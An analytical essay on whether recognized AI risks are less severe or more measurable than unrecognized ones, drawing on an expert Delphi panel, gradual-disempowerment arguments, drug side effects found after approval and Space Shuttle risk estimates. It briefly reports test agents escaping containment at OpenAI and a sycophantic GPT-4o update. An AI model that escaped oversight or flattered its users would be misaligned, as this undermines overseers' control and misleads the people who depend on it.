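Competitive dynamics is the risk that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems. OpenAI acknowledges competition in its framework, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Racing causes harm through other risks, such as the hasty release of a model that helps hackers, so companies that track those risks deal with some of the consequences.

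Power centralization means that a few companies or groups gain wealth and control through AI. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because AI developers are often well placed to capture the benefits. A company that benefits in this way has little reason to list power centralization as a risk.

False information covers falsehoods that an AI system produces or spreads unintentionally. Developers have many tests for this, but OpenAI used them mainly to track progress. The EU's code covers "harmful manipulation", but that mainly concerns deliberate influence.

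Companies at least partly cover the two domains with the highest chance of catastrophe and leave out the other three. The chance averages about 21% for the two they cover and 16% for the three they omit. The intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain, but it runs against the claim that recognized risks are less severe.

A clearer difference is that staff can test a model for the dangers companies track. They can ask it to write malicious software, but they can't learn how much power its owner has by questioning it. Researchers can measure power centralization through market shares and incomes, but not in the way OpenAI's framework requires. False information is the exception, since companies can test for it and still do not treat it as a severe risk.

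Companies might reasonably leave the social risks to others. Saeri and colleagues assign many of them to competition policy and labour protections, and a company's safety team could do little about inequality. But their panel held developers, alongside governments and regulators, highly responsible for most of the 24 risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Panellist Andrew Gamino-Cheong considered this mismatch one of the study's biggest lessons, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*.

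### The ranking after mitigation

The experts also rated each domain assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. This roughly tests what would remain after people deal with the risks they recognize. The experts still gave five domains more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk domain | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation | In company frameworks? |
|---|---|---|
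| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Partly |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Mostly |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No |
| Power centralization | 11% | No |

Mitigation lowered the two covered domains by 9 or 10 percentage points, to about the level of the three that companies leave out. The remaining danger is therefore more social than the original mix, though not more severe. This supports a weak version of the claim about the risks that remain after mitigation.

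The pattern isn't perfect, because experts also expected a 10-point fall for competitive dynamics, which companies do not track. Risks that start higher also have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### What governments write about

If companies leave social risks to governments, government documents should cover them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the 24 domains, used a language model to check about 1,000 documents for this coverage. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and proposals that belongs to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

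In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, the five risks covered by the most documents are security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy, and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, power centralization, and environmental harm. None of the experts' five most severe risks is among the five most covered, and one of them, power centralization, is among the five least covered. For that risk at least, governments do not seem to be filling the gap that companies leave.

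The documents in the AGORA archive are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most come from the United States, and many are only proposals. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that when the project began, researchers compared the language models with human reviewers on only six documents. The group's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misunderstood "governance failure", so that category's high ranking is uninformative. AGORA also includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so it could omit a general competition law that restrains an AI company.

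*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that governance follows what institutions are already able to do, which may explain the pattern better than measurability does. Its author scored 21 laws, standards and policies from 0 to 3 on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. Alignment and control had the highest average, at only 1.04, although Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment. AI companies already work on alignment. Job losses are measurable, but responding to them would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. One person's scores are not enough to confirm this explanation, but it fits false information and unemployment better than a shortage of tests does.

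### Risks that no expert could rank

The panel could rate only the risks on its list. The designers wanted the 24 domains to cover every AI risk, so they included no "other" category. They also used a taxonomy built from already documented risks. The repository has grown to 1,725 risks, from 967 in the comparison with model cards, and most still fit the 24 domains. This could mean the domains are nearly complete, or that people keep documenting the same kinds of risk.

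One of the listed risks did not fit the severity scale. The experts rated harm to AI systems themselves, in case such systems can suffer, but none of the scale's ten kinds of harm applied to an AI system, and participants struggled to adapt them. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

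The study covers only five years, so it also excludes any catastrophe after 2030, however severe. Its ranking therefore can't be used to test whether companies neglect distant risks. Finding risks that may be both severe and hard to see requires looking at individual arguments.

### Dai's list

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes some problems that the Delphi panel would recognize, such as the concentration of power after human-level AI arrives, manipulation by AI, and the difficulty of winning a race while staying safe. Others are much more obscure, including the foundations of probability theory, decision theory and *metaethics*, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

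*Metaphilosophy* is the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it right or wrong. It matters for AI if people come to rely on AI systems for advice about values, such as which artificial minds deserve rights. A developer can test a model's mathematics by checking its proofs and its programming by running the code, but philosophy has no agreed set of correct answers to test a model against.

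A developer could ask a model 100 ethical questions and score it by how often a panel of philosophers approves of its answers. Philosophers disagree, so the score would depend on who was on the panel. Training the model on their approval might also make it more persuasive without making it wiser, much as training on users' approval made GPT-4o more flattering. Dai thinks the problem requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. Until then, nobody can write a test that shows whether a model reasons well about values.

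Dai also worries that human judgment may fail when AI puts people in situations unlike any they have known, just as models perform worse on unfamiliar data. Someone might gain control of a space colony or a vast virtual world, and this power might corrupt their values or reveal what they already were. A company cannot test for this in advance, because a realistic test would have to give someone that power. The history of dictators offers some evidence, but even dictators have needed soldiers and workers who could refuse to obey.

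If Dai is right, reducing power centralization, a risk that experts recognize, could increase other risks that the panel never rated. When a reader proposed organizations that would spread AI power more widely, Dai replied that this would worsen almost everything on his list. He doubted that the average person cares more about metaethics than the head of an AI company does, or would be easier to persuade.

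### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that existing trends and incentives could permanently deprive people of influence over their societies, even if no AI system rebelled and no single advance transformed what AI can do.

Saeri and colleagues summarize an argument about how this could happen. Economies, governments and cultures currently need people's labour, thinking and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, since they can stop working, buy from someone else or vote a government out. As AI replaces what people contribute, that power may weaken.

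Suppose every company in a country replaces 5% of its remaining staff with AI each year. After 20 years, the companies employ about 36% ($0.95^{20}$) of the people they started with. Nothing happens in any year that anyone would report as an accident, and every AI system may have done what its owner wanted and passed every safety test.

Employment figures would show the change but not whether it was harmful. The same fall in employment could mean that people live comfortably on a public income they control through elections, or that they depend on institutions that no longer need them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure how well institutions respond to people over decades.

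*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of capable AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities. Because no single AI system or event causes this harm, much of the prevention would have to happen after AI systems are released, in how society adopts them and supports people.

The scenario is an argument about what could happen, and people dispute its steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted if, for example, workers who lost their jobs could no longer buy what companies sell, leaving those companies with less money to spend on AI.

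### Whether these problems can wait

Some people would leave the philosophical problems to later, more capable AI. Dai finds some hope in this because future AI advisers might explain the problems to leaders who cannot see them now. But the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks too few people are working on that. A commenter wasn't sure that developers could make a model better at philosophy before its other abilities improve, because philosophy depends on general skills such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion. If so, AI may get better at philosophy as it becomes more capable, which is a reason to wait, but developers could not easily make that happen sooner.

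The disagreement then depends on which decisions people make in the meantime. Waiting does little harm if they can revisit every important choice once better advisers exist, but it could be very harmful if a government or company uses AI to fix a set of values permanently before then.

Others doubt that some of the problems are real. Dai's list includes the possibility that people's choices could influence universes far larger than our own. A commenter responded to a related idea, that humanity might waste the resources of space, and suggested that humanity was never entitled to them. A sceptic could also deny that there is a correct way to do philosophy. An AI then couldn't fail to find it, but it would still matter whose way of reasoning the AI adopted.

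Not all philosophers who have heard of these problems consider them urgent. In *Why do you think this work has less value than solving philosophical problems in AI safety?*, a philosopher estimated that perhaps 50 of his colleagues engage with AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some have worked on Dai's topics. He thought the others either had not seen the list or were not convinced that these were the best problems for them to work on. Of these two groups, only those who had not seen the list might have a blind spot.

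Dai gives one reason to think that some neglect is not a considered choice. He believes people adopt moral views partly to gain status, but avoid the subject because saying so lowers their status. But he also reports that some problems on his list have become more legible over time. Nobody has rated the severity of the problems on his list alongside the Delphi panel's 24 domains, so they are only possible examples of severe unrecognized risks.

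### The view that catastrophes get too much attention

Some researchers think the bias is in the opposite direction, and that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

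The 3.4% for existential risk understates concern about advanced AI, because the survey had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total may be lower because an answer could fall into several categories. "Malicious use" could mean anything from a scam to a biological weapon, and Karanam notes that few respondents gave details.

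A person's greatest worry also isn't an estimate of expected harm. Someone who believes extinction has a 2% chance, which would make its expected harm enormous, might still worry more about losing their job next year. Karanam presents the answers as evidence of what researchers worry about, not as predictions. They do count against the idea that AI researchers in general are preoccupied with extinction. Everyday harms can be neglected too, as fraud was in the model cards and the research literature. Only 0.9% of respondents named fraud, though some answers about malicious use probably included it.

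In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and criticize both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating it like "a separate species". They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, reads the essay as leaving room for laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

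Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help someone cause a disaster. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that an attacker need not wait for companies to adopt the technology. They disagree with the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI needs extraordinary regulation partly because even its developers don't know some of its risks. Their main objection to restricting releases is that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would delay misuse only briefly.

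*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the premises that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage its risks by controlling it without aligning its goals with their own. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, the original essay's predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion. OpenAI's failure to contain its test agents in July 2026 is some evidence against relying on control alone, although better isolation might have stopped them.

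Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. This approach has an advantage over a list of tracked risks, because a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack that no AI company thought to test for. Resilience would help less against gradual disempowerment, in which the institutions that would have to respond lose their reasons to do so.

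## Drug side effects found after approval

The Delphi panel's severity ratings are forecasts, and nobody can compare them with outcomes yet. Medicine allows a better check because researchers count a drug's harms for years while doctors prescribe it. Before that, the manufacturer tests the drug on people, and a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve it. In this section, a recognized risk is one that the FDA and the manufacturer knew of at approval.

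Deciding whether to approve a drug is similar to deciding whether to release an AI model. According to the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), reviewers weigh a drug's known risks and any open safety questions against its benefits. The FDA warns that even rigorous testing will miss some risks that appear only when tens of thousands or millions of people take the drug.

### What a trial can detect

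Suppose $n$ patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk is $r$, the probability of seeing no cases is $(1-r)^n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain how to find the highest risk that is reasonably consistent with this result. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for $r$ gives approximately $3/n$. A trial of 3,000 patients could therefore find no cases of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people in every million who take the drug.

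If the harm affects 1 in 10,000, the chance that the trial includes even one case is

$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.26.$$

About three times out of four, the testers would see nothing.

Many trials are smaller than this. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the European Medicines Agency's version of an international guideline, recommends testing about 1,500 people in total for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. It does not require companies to characterize harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

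| People who took the drug | Highest risk consistent with no cases | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1% |
| 333 | 1 in 111 | 3% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new medicines* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports a median safety population of 333 people for rare-disease drugs that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and 1,787 for other drugs. The median for all new drugs fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

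Trials are also short. The guideline assumes that most side effects first appear within a few months, but acknowledges that the information on timing was incomplete. Short studies would find mostly early effects. The figure of 100 people for a year was based largely on what a group of that size could detect and what was practical. A harm that takes two years to develop could eventually affect every patient in a one-year trial, but the trial would end before any case appeared.

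### Harms that look like ordinary illness

People can see a case without recognizing it as a side effect. According to the FDA, severe liver injury so rarely happens on its own that a few well-documented cases are a warning even without a comparison group. Heart attacks are common, so to tell whether the drug causes them, testers need a group of similar patients not taking it.

Even then, a common harm can be hard to detect. Suppose 1,500 people take a drug for a year and 1,500 take a placebo, and the drug raises the risk of a heart attack that year from about 1% to 1.5%. The testers would expect about 15 heart attacks in the placebo group and 22 or 23 in the drug group. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five, so they could easily dismiss it. Yet among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 heart attacks a year, 50 times the number of cases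 from a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

### Safety events among 222 new drugs

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined how often serious problems with drugs emerge after approval. They took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay (2017) reports that they counted withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a US drug label), and safety communications, in which the FDA alerts the public to a new risk.

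| Event after approval | Number | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 3 | 2% |
| Boxed warning | 61 | 50% |
| Safety communication | 59 | 48% |
| Total | 123 | 100% |

The events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%, and the median time from approval to discovery was 4.2 years, according to Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed by Major Safety Actions*. Of the three withdrawn drugs, Bextra and Zelnorm raised the risk of heart problems, and Raptiva raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

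Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologics (drugs made from living cells) and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. They were also more common after *accelerated approval*, in which the FDA relies on a stand-in for the real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. However, drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer events, perhaps because their safety evidence was clearer.

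The share of drugs with a safety event after approval depends on what counts as an event. Downing and colleagues found events for 21.4% of cancer and blood drugs, the lowest share of any field, and for 60% of psychiatric drugs, as Fricker reports. But *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a share of 69% among 52 cancer drugs. That figure includes ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings, and only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning.

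Not every late warning identifies a real harm. The FDA put boxed warnings about psychiatric side effects on Chantix and Zyban, two drugs that help people stop smoking. It removed them after a later trial found similar rates of these side effects in every group, including the placebo group (Racoosin, 2025). But Downing's count could not have included harms that take 20 years to appear. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the analysis could not establish whether the "right number" of problems was coming to light.

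A newer study suggests that discovery has become somewhat faster. In 2007 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers to monitor approved drugs and require further studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The share of drugs with such an early action also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%, but that drop could be due to chance.

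### The case of rofecoxib

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can damage the stomach, and Merck hoped rofecoxib would do so less often. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain.

In the trials before approval, doctors monitored patients' stomachs closely. Using an endoscope, a camera on a tube, they found fewer ulcers in patients taking rofecoxib than in those taking ibuprofen (FDA, 1999). About 5,000 people had taken rofecoxib by then, and the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

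The FDA's reviewers had nevertheless raised the question of heart safety. According to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, they found it hard to draw conclusions from a few events at varying doses and lengths of treatment, and saw a need for more studies. As with sycophancy at OpenAI, people had thought of the risk but had no convincing measure of it to weigh against the good results.

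The choice of trial patients made the problem harder to see. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* notes that people with existing heart disease had little chance to take part in the trials. But in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of patients aged 65 and over with prescriptions for arthritis drugs also had prescriptions for heart or circulation drugs.

The first strong sign came from the VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. It compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach damage, but 0.5% of patients taking it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 20 heart attacks compared with four.

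Because VIGOR had no placebo group, this result could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the investigators favoured the second explanation and thought naproxen might protect the heart as aspirin does. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, which seems unlikely for a painkiller.

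In April 2002 the FDA added a heart precaution to the Vioxx label. *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly, 2002) reports that the new label also included two placebo-controlled studies that had found no difference in heart attacks and similar events, and that Merck suggested these tempered the warning. Someone who trusted those studies could reasonably have thought the drug was safe.

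APPROVe, a trial of rofecoxib for a different use, settled the matter. It compared the drug with a placebo for preventing growths in the colon. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that the trial's 2,586 patients had 46 harmful blood clots and similar events with rofecoxib and 26 with the placebo. The increased risk appeared after 18 months of treatment, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after approval and more than four years after the VIGOR results.

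With groups of equal size, the APPROVe figures mean about one extra event for every 65 patients. This harm was about 15 times as common as the guideline's 1-in-1,000 limit, so rarity does not explain why the earlier trials missed it. It developed slowly and looked like the ordinary heart disease of older people.

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that number by the APPROVe trial's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients, which gives a potential 1.3 million worldwide. The true figure could be far lower, because many people took the drug briefly for acute pain. If only a tenth took it for long enough to run the full risk, the same calculation gives about 130,000. But the calculation leaves out the higher underlying risk of patients who already had heart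 disease.

### How severe the late findings were

The record of drug side effects supports the claim that recognized risks are easier to measure than unrecognized ones. Drug testers find common, early harms first and tend to miss those that are rare, slow to appear or similar to ordinary illness, much as software testers remove the faults that cause frequent failures. The record also supports the claim that recognized risks are nearer, if "near" means soon after a patient starts treatment.

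It is less clear that the harms recognized before approval are milder than those found later. Regulators refuse many drugs with common, severe side effects, and companies abandon others before applying. Few such drugs reach patients, so the severe harms discovered later are mostly rare or slow to appear. This pattern would appear even if testers were equally good at noticing mild and severe harms. The FDA also approves some drugs with a boxed warning already on the label, so some severe risks are recognized from the start. Downing's study did not compare the severity of harms found before and after approval.

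Most late findings led to a warning, and only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn. So missed risks can be fairly common without being catastrophic. But withdrawal is an imperfect measure of a risk's severity because it also depends on the drug's benefits. A cancer drug that occasionally kills a patient may stay on the market if it saves many more, while a painkiller with the same risk would be withdrawn.

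A few drugs may also account for most of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three withdrawn drugs did 100 times as much unexpected harm as each of the 68 that received only warnings. The three would then account for $300/368$, or about 82%, of the total.

Regulators can use the record of past drugs to allow for risks they have missed. If future drugs resemble those in Downing's study, about three in ten will have a serious safety event within roughly 12 years of approval, even if nobody can predict which ones. That rate gives the FDA a reason to keep monitoring drugs once they are on the market, but it doesn't show how severe the next unexpected problem will be.

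### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, so researchers could combine evidence from patients who took rofecoxib in 1999 with evidence from those who took it in 2004. By contrast, if a harm from GPT-4o took 18 months to appear, OpenAI would have updated the model seven or eight times in that period.

Use of a drug usually grows gradually as doctors start prescribing it, although the FDA warns in *Guidance for Industry* that many more people may take a new drug within a fairly short time. AI companies can reach people much faster. Rofecoxib took five years to reach 80 million people, while OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic update in two days to a service with 500 million weekly users.

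Medicine also has established ways to detect harm. Patients and doctors report suspected side effects to regulators, and researchers can compare prescriptions with hospital records. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and describes voluntary reports as poor at detecting increases in common illnesses. By comparison, the AI incident databases depend mainly on news stories, and outside researchers usually have no record of who used which model and what happened to them afterwards.

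AI developers can test cheaply, which is a large advantage over drug developers. A company could run a million simulated conversations before a release, and if none showed a particular failure, the $3/n$ rule would put its rate below about 3 in a million. That estimate holds only if the simulated conversations resemble real ones and the company can recognize the failure. Such testing doesn't help with slow effects on people, because nobody can quickly simulate a year of someone's life.

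Drugs also harm people one at a time, so the early victims of a side effect can alert doctors before most eventual users have taken the drug. This is part of the reason missed risks in medicine so often lead to new warnings. An AI system that helped someone release a biological weapon might cause most of its harm in a single event, with no earlier cases to learn from.

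## Estimated and actual risk on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's record can show how the gap between perceived and true risk changes over time. The medical record can't, because regulators rarely put one figure on a drug's total risk. NASA, the US space agency, flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in January 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003. Managers, engineers and contractors estimated the chance of such a loss at various times, and at the end of the programme NASA calculated what it had probably been. Here, perceived risk is the estimate made at the time, and the later calculation stands in for true risk. A risk counts as recognized if the managers who approved launches gave it weight.

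### Estimates before *Challenger*

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In an appendix to its 1986 report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

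Estimates for the main engines differed just as widely. Management again said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The managers had evidence against their figure. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. NASA officials discounted this record because those rockets carried no people, and argued that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate of each of the Shuttle's two solid rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

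Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list two contractors' estimates of the Shuttle's risk in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. In 1982, one firm relied on engineering judgment and estimated the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In 1983, another firm made more use of data and estimated it at about 1 in 35, which was much closer to NASA's later calculation.

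According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, early risk estimates for the Moon programme were disturbingly high, and NASA stopped making them to avoid public concern.

### Recalculating the risk of each flight

A *probabilistic risk assessment* is a model that lists the ways a system could fail, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest model of the Shuttle, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at important points in the programme, given the vehicle's design at each.

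The result was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle on the first flight and 1 in 90 by the third-to-last, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). An earlier internal version put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, according to a newspaper report quoted by collectSPACE.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over its first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed the main causes. Engineers often expect a new machine to become safer more steadily. The follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), describes how the risk sometimes rose, for example when NASA disabled the ejection seats. Big Think reports that NASA provided no means of escape after the test flights because it had concluded that all unknowns would be resolved by then.

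The Shuttle's two losses are consistent with these figures but don't confirm them. A risk of 1 in 12 on each of the first 25 flights gives about two expected losses. Even if all 110 later flights had been as safe as the last ones, they would have added 1.2, for a total of about 3.3. A programme with that expected total would have two losses or fewer about 36% of the time. The expected total was higher than that because many of the later flights were riskier than the last ones, so either NASA was somewhat lucky or the model overstates the early risk.

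The early flights alone are not enough to distinguish Hamlin's figure from the engineers' figure, because they fit both almost equally well. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 1.0% if the risk per flight is 1 in 12, as Hamlin estimated, and 0.8% if it is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. The record fits the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 very badly, since that risk would give only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights.

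### How the gap changed

The table gives expected losses per 1,000 flights.

| Period | Estimate at the time | Later calculation | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Challenger*, managers | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Before *Challenger*, engineers | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Return to flight, 1988 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| 1998, before a change to the foam | 4 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| 1998, after the change | 4 | 44 | 40 | 11 |
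| Just before *Columbia* | 8 | At least 17 | At least 9 | At least 2 |
| Last flights | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The official estimates from 1988 until *Columbia* come from The New York Times (2005). Some of the later calculations are approximate. The figure of 100 comes from the earlier internal version, and the figures for 1988 to *Columbia* combine percentage changes reported by Benjamin and colleagues with a curve they fitted to the Shuttle's risk. The final gap of zero means little, because NASA used essentially the same model for both figures. The table omits hazards that nobody discovered.

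The gap between estimated and actual risk mostly narrowed, which counts against the claim that it grows as people solve known problems. It narrowed most after *Challenger*, when a redesign lowered the actual risk by about 40 losses per 1,000 flights and NASA's more realistic estimate narrowed the gap by another 20.

NASA made the Shuttle safer between 1988 and 1998, and its official estimate of the risk fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 254. The gap between the true risk and the estimated risk halved, but the ratio of true to estimated risk doubled. The rising ratio was not bad news, because the true risk had fallen by more percentage points than the estimated risk.

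The gap between estimated and actual risk then widened abruptly. A federal directive required NASA to stop using Freon when applying insulating foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank. After the change, debris hit the vehicle much more often and the total risk rose by about 80%, while NASA's official estimate was at its lowest since *Challenger*. A fix can widen the gap by solving one problem and making another worse, as this one did.

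Successful flights did little to correct the estimates. Feynman found that officials often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it. Better analysis sometimes helped without an accident. New assessments had raised the estimated risk to 1 in 123 before *Columbia* was lost. But managers were still claiming 1 in 100,000 when *Challenger* was lost, although the contractor's estimate of 1 in 35 had been available for more than two years.

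### Seals and foam

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the Shuttle's booster rockets. On *Challenger*, hot gas burned through two of these rings. Gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, and engineers knew that the rings could fail in the cold.

NASA had measured the damage from one flight, on which gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the value it predicted.

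A hazard can be measurable and still get too little weight. Measurements of the shuttle's seals should have alarmed officials but made them more confident.

A piece of foam from the external tank hit *Columbia*'s left wing at about 850 km/h, according to the accident board's findings on Spaceflight Now. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the Shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Engineers had known that foam could damage the vehicle, but nobody had properly checked the models that predicted this damage across the full range of flight conditions.

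Benjamin and colleagues estimated how large the risk of the first flight would have looked if neither accident had happened. They reduced the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage to their much lower modern values, which lowered the total risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. These two hazards therefore accounted for about 70% of the risk.

Much of the failure came from relying on the managers' judgment instead of the engineers'. The managers' estimate of the risk was 1,000 times lower than the engineers', but the engineers' estimate was also too low, by a factor of about ten according to the later calculation. Using the engineers' estimate would have reduced the error from a factor of about 10,000 to about ten, but it would still have understated the risk by about 90 losses per 1,000 flights.

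Some hazards were unknown. Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, writes that it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when *Challenger* was lost. One had been present on at least 24 flights. In a rare emergency, it would have cut off fuel to the jets that steered the vehicle, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. Feynman had judged the process for checking this software to be of the highest quality. NASA later put the risk of a fatal software error on the first flight at 1 in 600, only about 2% of the total risk.

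This comparison can't show whether recognized risks are less severe than unrecognized ones, because every hazard in it has the same outcome, the loss of the crew. The two Shuttle accidents do give some support to the claim about measurability. In both, one part of the vehicle damaged another, and tests of separate parts tend not to reveal such interactions. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions might have revealed them, but those tests cost too much to repeat often.

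### A margin for unknown and underappreciated risks

NASA already added reserves to its estimates of cost and weight. Benjamin and colleagues proposed doing the same for risk. Their *margin* is the difference between a new system's total risk and its risk from known hazards, and they suggested estimating it as a multiple of the known risk. In a 2014 version of the paper, they gave the following guidelines.

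| Margin as a multiple of known risk | Type of system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and risk has levelled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with schedule and cost at least as important as safety | Atlas rocket |
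| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with schedule or cost at least as important as safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | New technology and extreme time pressure, with safety a much lower priority | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

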